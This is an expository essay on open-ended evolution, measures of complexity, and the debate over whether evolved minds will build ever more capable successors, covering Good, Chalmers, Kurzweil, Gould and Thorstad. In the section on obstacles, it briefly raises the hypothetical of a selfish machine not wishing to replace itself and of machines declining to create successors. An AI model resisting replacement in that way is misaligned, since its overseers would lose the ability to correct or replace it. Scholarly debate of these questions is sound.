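# Whether open-ended evolution could yield systems that model their own origins and build more complex successors

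## The question and the ideas it rests on

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new forms instead of settling into a stable state. Life on Earth is the standard example. Over roughly four billion years it has gone from single cells to plants and animals, including one species, humans, that studies its own origins and designs machines. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, machines and synthetic chemistry, have tried to build systems whose complexity grows in the same way. The question is whether open-ended evolution, in nature or in a computer, could yield systems that describe how they arose and then design successors more complex than themselves. If it could, would complexity grow ever faster or level off?

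People who answer these questions differently often turn out to mean different things by "open-ended", "complex", "model" and "design", so the definitions come first.

### What counts as open-ended

In *Open-Ended Evolution*, the report of a 2015 workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) start by loosely defining an open-ended system as one that can keep producing novel organisms and never stops changing. They note that some researchers also require the maximum complexity of the organisms, or the complexity of the whole ecosystem, to rise over time. They found little agreement on which definition to adopt.

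A system can produce novelty forever without doing anything interesting. Alastair Channon, one of the workshop's speakers, gave the example of strings of bits evolving in an environment that favours longer strings. Each record length is a new adaptive trait, and the series never ends. But Channon did not want to define open-ended evolution by rising complexity either, because researchers want to find out whether it causes complexity to rise, and such a definition would assume that it does. He instead added the condition that accumulated adaptive success must keep increasing.

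Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, reviewed the literature and similarly concluded that unbounded novelty is necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, while unbounded complexity is sufficient but not necessary. They give bacteria as an example of simple organisms that can keep producing novelty. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) quotes another definition, from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. It requires that the possible types far outnumber the individuals in any realistic population, so it depends on what a system could produce rather than on what it does produce.

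Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *Open-Ended Evolution and Open-Endedness*, replaced a single definition with a list of kinds of open-endedness. Some are kinds of novelty: new adaptations, new kinds of entities, major transitions (in which formerly separate individuals merge into a larger one, as cells did in the first animals) and the evolution of evolvability. The others are growth in the complexity of entities and of their interactions. This seems right as a description of the field, but a claim about ever more complex successors needs the complexity half of the list, because a system could keep producing novelty forever without producing anything more complex.

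### Three kinds of novelty

"New" has the same problem as "open-ended", since almost any change is new in some respect. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore define novelty relative to a model, which is an observer's description of what a system contains and how it can vary. They add a meta-model, the set of concepts the observer uses to write such descriptions, roughly as a map's key provides the symbols used on the map.

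Variation is novelty within the model, such as a finch's beak growing longer when the model already has a variable for beak size. Innovation changes the model. When a new species joins an ecosystem, the observer must add it to the model but already has the concept of a species. Emergence changes the meta-model. When bacterial cells evolved into eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and other internal compartments, an observer who knew only bacteria would have needed a new level of organisation to describe them.

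Banzhaf and colleagues count innovation and emergence as open-ended, but not variation, because ordinary machines also vary all the time. A car, for example, undergoes many events without any change in the number or kind of its parts. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, keeps these three categories but renames them exploratory, expansive and transformational, and argues that the exploratory kind can be open-ended too. A fixed space of possibilities can be so large that evolution could not visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe. That is enough for what Banzhaf and colleagues call effective open-endedness, as opposed to the theoretical kind, which never ends even in principle.

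Banzhaf and colleagues also count differently from Taylor. For them, a new level of organisation emerges once, and later arrivals at that level are innovations. Taylor compares everything with the model the observer held at the start, so a second major transition still counts as transformational. Part of this difference is a matter of labelling, but it means that two people can watch the same history and disagree about whether it has stopped being open-ended. Emergence also does not guarantee progress. For example, bacteria that enter a symbiosis with a larger organism can lose much of their own complexity.

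### Definitions built around an observer or a learner

If novelty depends on who is looking, one option is to put the observer into the definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, do this. A system produces a series of artifacts. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them predicts a later one, number $T$, with an error $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions on the expected error:

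- Novelty: for every $t$ and every $T>t$ there is a still later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
- Learnability: whenever $t<t'<T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Having seen more of the past always helps.

A television that shows only static fails the novelty requirement, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, there is nothing more to learn. A television that occasionally switches to a random, unrelated channel fails the learnability requirement, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft is novel to a mouse, but the mouse cannot learn from it. A student of aerospace engineering finds it both novel and learnable, while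 a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in it. A system can also stop being open-ended over time. Hughes and colleagues call AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, finitely open-ended because its novelty began to plateau after about a month of training.

If a system outgrows its makers and becomes too complicated for people to learn from, it therefore stops being open-ended for people, even if it remains inventive by its own standards.

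Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a learner can generate novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their setting is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action (classically, which of several slot machines to play) and receives a reward. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level $\rho$ as the least information about the environment that suffices to pick an action with expected reward at least $\rho$:

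$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

$\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ for the chosen action, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its average reward, and $I$ for the information that $\theta$ and $A$ share. An environment is open-ended if some learner can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time. A row of $N$ machines is not open-ended, because naming the best one never takes more than $\log N$ of information. Even infinitely many machines are not open-ended if their payoffs are independent, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example has infinitely many switches, each with its own unknown value, which is negative on average. The learner can always find more switches worth turning on. Useful learning can continue without limit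 even if the reward is capped, because a capped version of this environment is still open-ended.

This defines improvement better than the observer-based definition does, but it assumes a fixed reward. Natural evolution has none, because what counts as success for an organism changes as its neighbours evolve. The definition therefore fits a designer with a goal better than it fits the biosphere. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, objects more broadly that most definitions make researchers decide in advance what to track, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions nobody anticipated. This objection also applies to the definition from Hughes and colleagues, because their observer must choose how to score errors before seeing the system.

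### Four ways to measure complexity

A definition of open-ended evolution that requires complexity to rise also needs a way to measure complexity, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) treats this as the main difficulty with such definitions. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett compared measures using examples close to these three strings of a million decimal digits: all zeros, rolls of a ten-sided die, and the second million digits of pi.

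Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A one-line program prints the zeros. A slightly longer one computes pi, discards the first million digits and prints the next million. The die rolls almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves, about 3.3 million bits. Chedid, in *On Natural Representations of Objects*, gives the counting argument behind this. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but only $2^n-1$ shorter programs, so at least one string of every length cannot be compressed at all. By the same kind of counting, more than half cannot be compressed by more than one bit. Bennett regards the measure as one of randomness and not of organisation because noise scores highest.

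Bennett prefers logical depth, the running time that a near-shortest program needs to output the object. He reasons that the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of an object, so its running time represents the length of the object's plausible history, an argument he restated in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012). The zeros are shallow. So are the die rolls, because their shortest program contains the digits and prints them. The digits of pi are probably deep, though nobody has ruled out a fast shortcut. Under what Bennett calls a slow growth law, a quick process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, which makes depth a suitable measure for evolution. But an old rock is still shallow if a computer could replay its ageing quickly.

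The simplest approach is to count the kinds of parts. For the strings, that means the number of different digits, and for an animal it might mean the number of cell types. This count ignores how the parts fit together.

Functional information is defined relative to a task, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible configurations that perform the task at or above a given level. Suppose a lock opens to any string that begins with four zeros. One string in 10,000 does, so a string that opens the lock has about 13.3 bits of functional information. The string of zeros has that much and the other two have none, but a different lock could reverse the order. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) takes the measure from the biologist Jack Szostak and coworkers and applies it to examples such as the speed of an enzyme and the resistance of a sand dune to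 disturbance. Bennett had set functional definitions aside for his purposes because, he argued, a fossil is complex even though it does nothing.

| Measure | Million zeros | Million die rolls | Second million digits of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | very low | about 3.3 million bits | low |
| Logical depth | low | low | probably high |
| Kinds of parts | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Functional information for the four-zeros lock | 13.3 bits | 0 | 0 |

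No two rows give the same ranking. Measures of complexity can also rank real organisms in unexpected ways. *Informational laws of genome structures* (2016) reports an index of how far a genome lies from a random genome of the same length, and maize scores 3.67 while primates score below 1. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* (2008), a modeling study, notes that a measure based on conserved sequences gives a lower score to a system with more species if it is applied to all the sequences at once. Both groups of researchers took the odd result as a reason to change the calculation. That may be sensible, but it means they already had a ranking in mind. A claim that complexity has risen should always name the measure used.

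### What it could mean to model one's own origin

A system can hold a blueprint of itself, as every cell does in its genome. Banzhaf and colleagues even say that life may be defined as an entity with a model of itself, in which the genome is the code and the body in a sense executes it. In this report, a self-description is any such blueprint, meaning a representation inside a system from which someone or something could rebuild or simulate the system. It covers only the system's present structure. For example, a bacterium copies its genome without any account of how that genome came about.

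An origin model is a system's account of the process that produced it. Evidence of that process is not enough, because someone still has to interpret it. Bennett points out that a fossil contains plenty of such evidence, and so does a genome, which carries what he calls frozen accidents, evolutionary choices that could have gone another way. An origin model does not require a blueprint, since Charles Darwin published a largely correct account of how species arise without knowing what a gene was.

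A system can also model itself to predict its own behaviour. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) take up the biologist Robert Rosen's idea that organisms are anticipatory systems, which act on the output of an internal model that includes themselves. They argue that such a model can never be entirely correct and that its errors are occasionally a source of novelty. People predicted their own behaviour, with mixed success, long before they had genetics or a theory of evolution, so this kind of self-model doesn't require a model of one's origins.

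These ideas are distinct enough that an argument about one rarely applies to another. For example, a proof that a machine can contain its own blueprint does not show that it could work out where it came from, and a limit on a system's ability to predict itself does not prevent it from studying evidence of its origins, such as fossils.

### Varied copies and designed successors

A successor is any system that an earlier system produced. Most successors in the history of life are imperfect copies. A parent reproduces, the copying introduces errors, and the environment then determines which variants persist. Nothing in the process represents the offspring before it exists. Soros and colleagues report the view that evolution is creative but lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity.

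A representation of a designed successor exists before the successor does. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish describing a thing from designing it by where the error lies. A scientific model is wrong if it disagrees with the world, but if a bridge falls down, the bridge is wrong. In a talk that Taylor and colleagues summarise, Mark Bedau listed intentionally directed progress among the ways technology evolves differently from organisms.

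Many cases fall between design and selection on varied copies. A dog breeder chooses which animals reproduce but does not write their genes, and a programmer running an evolutionary algorithm designs the test but leaves the solutions to variation. The distinction still matters for speed. A designer can discard a bad idea without building it, and can make many changes at once that would each be harmful alone. Under selection, every variant has to be built before it can be tested, and each intermediate form usually has to survive.

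### The question as a chain

With these terms the question breaks into five steps:

1. Self-replicators arise, that is, structures that bring about copies of themselves.
2. Their descendants keep growing more complex, by some stated measure.
3. Some of them come to model their own origin, in the sense of knowing the history.
4. They design successors better than themselves.
5. The gains compound, so that each improvement makes the next one easier or larger.

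Self-replicators have arisen on Earth at least once, and some of their descendants are far more complex than the earliest cells by most measures. Whether something drives that growth in complexity, and whether it can continue, are separate questions. Tierra and later digital worlds are attempts to reproduce the growth in software. Humans are the only known system that models its own origins. This one case shows that such a system can evolve, but it is very weak evidence about how likely that is. John von Neumann's self-reproducing automata are a theoretical starting point for designing better successors, and the idea that the gains would compound goes back to an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good.

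The full claim is less likely to be true than any one of its steps, because it requires all of them. Modeling one's own origins is a partial exception, since designing a better successor may not require it. An engineer who has a machine's self-description, if it is a good one, and a way to test changes can improve the machine without any theory of where it came from. However, humans, the only species known to attempt to design a better successor, also model their own origins.

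Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues had already brought these questions together in *Open Problems in Artificial Life* (2000), which listed fourteen problems for the field, from making a molecular proto-organism in the laboratory to determining what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life. The last group of problems concerns how life relates to mind, machines and culture. It includes demonstrating the emergence of intelligence and mind in an artificial living system, and evaluating how machines will influence the next major evolutionary transition. Bedau and colleagues wrote that many people thought it only a matter of time before machines could reproduce, set their own goals and evolve autonomously. They called this last group more speculative than the rest, but saw the potential for significant progress on at least the first ten problems within a decade. The review *Artificial life*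 (2021) counted none of the fourteen as solved.

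## The case that evolved minds will build ever more capable successors

Natural selection produced minds that design machines. People who expect the process to continue argue that a machine with a better mind than ours would also be a better designer, so the machines it designed would be better still.

### Good's intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the classic statement of this argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to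 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) spells out a step that Good left implicit. A machine that is better than people at design can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. If people designed the machine, it is one of the things people can design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, giving a series in which every machine is more intelligent than the last. The argument does not establish the size of the gains, and a series can rise forever without passing some fixed level.

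Designing machines is an intellectual activity almost by definition. Whether anyone can build the first ultraintelligent machine is an empirical question, and Good had already sketched a route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into human forms. Good inferred that the main problem is perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. Its makers could educate this machine, give it a description of its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

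Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978, and in 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. His wrong dates suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they are much weaker evidence against his claim about what would happen after it.

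### Machine intelligence as a stage of evolution

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the rise of humans. He estimated that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can simulate a change in their heads before making it. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would be as radical a departure from the human past as humans are from other animals. Vinge did not think speed alone was enough. He asked whether running a dog's mind very fast for a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, and he reserved the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that are more than fast.

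Vinge also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If it was never going to arrive, he expected improvements in computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s because people would have failed to automate the increasingly complex design work.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had described a similar change as a "genetic takeover" in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Humans already rely on a large and growing body of information outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. This culture still depends on human bodies to maintain and extend it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec argued, culture could evolve independently of human biology. In *The Age of Robots* he drew what he called a loose parallel between the development of robots and the evolution of animal intelligence. Industrial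 machinery without computers was like single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the early 1990s were like simple invertebrates. Later robots would learn like mammals, model their world like primates and eventually reason like humans. He later predicted that machines would reach human level in 2040.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, turned the idea of one continuous process into a general law. His argument runs as follows:

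1. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, and the next stage uses them. Progress therefore speeds up exponentially.
2. As a process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources. The rate of exponential growth then itself grows exponentially.
3. Biological evolution is one such process. Technology is another, which grew out of the first and continues it.
4. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential. A different method then takes over and growth continues.

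In Kurzweil's account, "order" increases, and by order he means how well information fits a purpose. This concept is closer to functional information than to Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth.

As evidence, he offered a timeline of evolution and a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. In the timeline, the first steps of life took billions of years, major changes in the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. In the plot, calculations per second for a given cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to follow the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

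The computing data are much better evidence than the timeline, because the timeline depends on which events someone chooses to count as major steps. But the data measure the price of calculation, not the ability to design. People designed all 49 machines, with growing help from earlier ones. The last step of the argument also extrapolates from four past replacements, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees a fifth. Kurzweil did not predict infinite growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge with finite matter and energy.

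In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that life and intelligence are both forms of computation, and that the same process runs through cells, brains and AI systems. An organism has to carry and execute instructions in order to reproduce, and that is already a kind of computing. Whether the broader claim is true depends partly on how broadly one defines computation. If he is right, there is one less reason to think that machines could not continue what evolution began. His argument doesn't show that they will improve on it, because a process can continue without getting better at producing its next stage.

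### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers put the case into a form in which critics have to say exactly what they reject. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
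2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to proceed. The conclusion, that there will be AI++ absent defeaters, follows logically from the premises.

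Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour), and that the emulation would be AI. The first two claims are empirical, and the third is nearly true by definition because he measures intelligence by behaviour. The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

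Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the evolutionary argument. However rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who asks about it must belong to a species in which it did, so the human case tells us little about how hard the process is. In his *Introduction* (2012) to a symposium on Chalmers's paper, Awret reports that Shulman and Bostrom partly rescued the argument with cases of convergent evolution, in which similar abilities, such as the intelligence of octopuses, evolved independently. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers kept the evolutionary argument but made it secondary to emulation, which seems the right weight for it.

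The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since parents who get better at reproducing do not thereby have cleverer children. Brain emulation has the same problem, because beyond some point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, since people can usually improve the programs and algorithms involved. Extending an extendible method yields AI+ by definition. The empirical claim is that AI will come from such a method, or from one that soon leads to such a method.

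Reproduction combined with selection produced humans from much less intelligent ancestors. Chalmers notes that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he uses "creation" in a more direct sense, and his argument is about designed successors.

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. A system eventually learns all it can from a fixed collection of human data, so to go beyond human knowledge it has to keep generating and testing new ideas. They propose building open-ended systems on top of foundation models, large models trained on broad data, which already capture much of what people know and find interesting. They also argue that everything needed to do this is now available.

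This is plausible as a necessary condition, but not a sufficient one. The thesis is also partly a matter of definition, because a machine that kept making discoveries that surprised and taught people would almost automatically count as open-ended under the paper's observer-based definition.

### The proportionality thesis

Everything after AI+ rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also gives a version that does not assume intelligence is a single thing. Take any capacity that we can compare between systems, such as programming ability, and call its level $G$. Let $G'(x)$ be the highest level of $G$ in any system that $x$ could create. The capacity is self-amplifying, starting from people, if it meets two conditions:

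- People can create a system with more of it than they have: $G'(\text{people}) > G(\text{people})$.
- Along the line of successors, whenever $G(a) > G(b)$, it is also true that $G'(a)/G'(b) \ge G(a)/G(b)$.

Let $A_0$ be people and $A_1$ the first improved system, and let $\delta = G(A_1)/G(A_0)$, which is greater than 1. By the second condition, $G'(A_1) \ge \delta\, G'(A_0)$. Since people created $A_1$, $G'(A_0)$ is at least $G(A_1)$. So $G'(A_1) \ge \delta\, G(A_1)$, which means $A_1$ can create an $A_2$ with at least $\delta$ times its own level. Repeating the step gives $G(A_n) \ge \delta^n G(A_0)$, if each system creates the best successor it can.

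The derivation is mathematical, but whether any real capacity meets the two conditions is an empirical question. The answer also depends on the scale used to measure the capacity. If $G$ rises by 10% each generation, the logarithm of $G$ rises by a fixed amount, which is an ever smaller percentage of its current level. A capacity can therefore be self-amplifying on one scale and not on another. Chalmers responds by restricting the argument to measures that roughly match our intuitions about intelligence, which is reasonable but makes the thesis hard to test.

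Small differences in the gains have large effects. Suppose the human level is 1, the first machine is 10% better, and superintelligence is 100 times the human level, a figure Chalmers uses as an example. The table compares a constant gain with two kinds of shrinking gain.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 117 | none |
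| 10%, then nine-tenths of the previous gain each time | 1.9 | 2.6 | about 2.65 |
| 10%, then half of the previous gain each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | about 1.21 |

With a constant gain of 10%, the 49th generation passes 100 times the human level. If each gain is half the last, as in Chalmers's example of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the series never gets more than about 21% above the human level, and most of that comes from the first two generations. If each gain is a tenth smaller than the last, the series never reaches three times the human level. Every machine in all three rows is better than its designer, so without the proportionality thesis, Good's reasoning is compatible with any of them.

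Chalmers finds the thesis somewhat plausible, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence. He argues that small differences in design ability among humans lead to large differences in what they design. In his example, Alan Turing was only relatively slightly better at design than an average person, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers suggests that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities might therefore produce an increase well above 10% in the next generation.

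The example shows that a slightly better designer can produce something far more useful, but the thesis requires the product to be a better designer too, and early computers could not design anything. Turing also drew on the work of many other people, so it is hard to credit the whole difference to his ability. The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, has argued that improvements tend to get harder to find as a field advances.

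### Obstacles and Chalmers's reply to his commentators

Chalmers describes three classes of obstacles to an intelligence explosion, one of which is structural obstacles that prevent a capacity from amplifying itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, people might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might diminish. He considers diminishing gains perhaps the most serious of these structural obstacles, and thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near an upper limit.

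Correlation obstacles arise if a capacity grows explosively but the abilities people care about don't grow with it. Programming ability, for instance, might improve greatly without much improvement in solving social problems. Chalmers replies that better designers might still be able to build separate systems with the missing abilities.

Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, could prevent an intelligence explosion. Some are situational, such as disasters or shortages of energy and money. Others are motivational, such as people preventing the research or machines declining to create their successors. Good suggested in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and that people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. Vinge disagreed, because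 he thought every advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first.

In the 2012 reply, Chalmers counted seven wholehearted sceptics among the 26 contributions and thought only three of them had engaged with his arguments in detail. One was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who objected that a series of exponentially shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum improvement $\delta$ at every step. This is logically correct, but the dispute then becomes whether real systems can keep achieving that minimum, and McDermott's objection is a reason to doubt the premise that they can.

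McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, after which more intelligent systems would find new methods. He added that speed and numbers could offset much of the effect of diminishing returns. A being that accomplished in one second what the Manhattan Project accomplished in five years would be far beyond us even if its individual thoughts were no cleverer than a physicist's.

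Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers could never produce superintelligence because they can never create machines of a higher computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same computational class, which would leave plenty of room for improvement within it.

Another sceptic, Igor Aleksander, held that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain without understanding it, and that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a different route. If he is right, a successor's designer does not need a full theory of its own mind.

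Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for an intelligence explosion might depend largely on it. The closest he came to testing it was a parody that a teacher in a Berkeley audience suggested to him. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of a teacher's activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

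Nobody expects a succession of teachers, each training a better one, to produce a superteacher. Chalmers doubts that extending ordinary training methods could do it, and a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limited capacity of the human brain would probably also make the gains diminish. A defender of Good's argument can reply that machine designers, unlike teachers, can change the hardware as well as the training. That removes one cause of diminishing gains, but a better designer of minds may still not be proportionately better at making designers.

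## The case that complexity has no upward drive and improvement slows

People who doubt that evolved minds will build ever more capable successors mostly give one of two reasons. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution has no general tendency to make organisms more complex, and that minds like ours are an accident that would probably not happen again. Other sceptics accept that machines will help design better machines, but expect each improvement to be harder than the last.

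### Gould's drunkard's walk

In his 1996 book *Full House*, Gould compared the history of life to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and a gutter. Each lurch is equally likely to take him toward either side. Only the wall stops him, so he eventually ends up in the gutter even though his lurches don't favor that direction.

In an earlier essay in Scientific American, Gould argued that life has a similar wall. For reasons of chemistry and physics, life began near the lowest complexity a living thing can have. Lineages that became simpler moved into a range of complexity that other simple organisms already occupied. A few lineages became more complex and extended the range upward.

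A small calculation shows how complexity can increase without an upward drive. Suppose many lineages start at level 0, the lowest possible complexity. At each step, a lineage is equally likely to move up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there when it would otherwise move down. After four steps, out of every 16 lineages, 6 are at level 0, 4 at level 1, 4 at level 2, 1 at level 3 and 1 at level 4.

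| Steps | Share at level 0 | Mean level | Level reached by the top one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 1.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 8% | 7.5 | about 33 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 79 | about 329 |

Mean and maximum complexity both keep rising, although a lineage is more likely to gain complexity than lose it only when it is at the lower limit. Without that limit, the mean would stay at 0 while the extremes spread in both directions.

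Level 0 is the most common in every row, but its share shrinks. Gould held that the bacterial peak has never moved and has only grown taller. The model fits this claim if the number of lineages also grows. For example, with 1,000 lineages at step 100 and a million at step 10,000, the number at level 0 rises from about 80 to about 8,000.

The maximum complexity among lineages can rise even if most evolutionary steps go down. Gould (2001), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, said that much of evolution reduces the complexity of bodies. Suppose 60% of steps go down and 40% go up. The population settles with a third of lineages at the minimum, level 0, and a mean level of 2. But the most complex of a thousand lineages is at about level 17, and the most complex of a million is at about level 34.

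According to Clean Language's *has biological progress had too much to drink*, Gould thought people see progress because they follow only the most complex organism of each period, from bacteria through ferns and dinosaurs to humans. In baseball, too, a change in the spread looks like a trend. According to the summary of Gould's book in Science Musings (1996), season batting averages above .400 disappeared because the gap between the best and worst players narrowed, not because batters got worse.

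*The "Drunkard's Walk" Theory of Complexity*, a critical review, reads Gould as denying that natural selection produces complexity at all. His model doesn't require that claim, because selection could cause every step as long as local conditions favour simpler bodies about as often as more complex ones. A parasite, for example, may do better without organs that its host makes unnecessary.

I think Gould's argument shows that the rise from bacteria to humans doesn't prove an upward drive. It doesn't rule out a drive, because a random walk with an upward bias would also produce a rising maximum. To tell a biased walk from an unbiased one, biologists have to check whether lineages well above the minimum complexity for life gain complexity more often than they lose it.

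### Whether minds would evolve again

Gould also argued that history depends on long chains of unpredictable events, a dependence he called contingency. He imagined rerunning evolution from an early point and expected a different outcome each time. If the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs had missed, for instance, mammals might have remained small and marginal. If ten independent events each had an even chance of going the way our ancestors needed, the chance of all ten doing so would be 1 in 1,024.

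That figure is for a single route. If 1,000 other independent routes, each just as unlikely, also led to an animal that could do science, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 62%. So Gould was almost certainly right that *Homo sapiens* would not recur, but an animal with a comparable mind might still evolve. Nobody knows how many routes there are. Intelligence of some kind has evolved several times, but only one living species studies its own origins.

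If minds like ours are a rare accident, the same process would seldom produce them on other planets or in a simulated world. But people already exist, and they try to improve on what they have. Their designs therefore don't follow a random walk, so doubts about designed successors have to rest on a different argument.

### Thorstad's five reasons

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but questions whether self-improvement would then raise their intelligence by orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. Even exponential growth can be slow: at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Many advocates of the singularity hypothesis therefore assume singular growth, which in a mathematical model passes every finite level before a fixed date.

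Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he argues that a steep trend is not enough. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations projections he cites show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first, much as people catch the easiest fish first in a pond that is never restocked. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the productivity of the research behind that growth fell by a factor of 18.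 Thorstad says machines might be better at finding ideas, but the easy ones would still be scarce.

Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks will slow improvement. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the other tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A machine that writes programs in seconds may still have to wait for someone to mine materials and build a factory. Thorstad adds that physical limits will eventually slow any particular route to improvement. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and packing them more densely makes chips harder to keep from overheating.

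Thorstad's last reason is that capability improves more slowly than hardware. The largest chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. A Princeton CITP post also shows chess programs' Elo ratings rising in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years.

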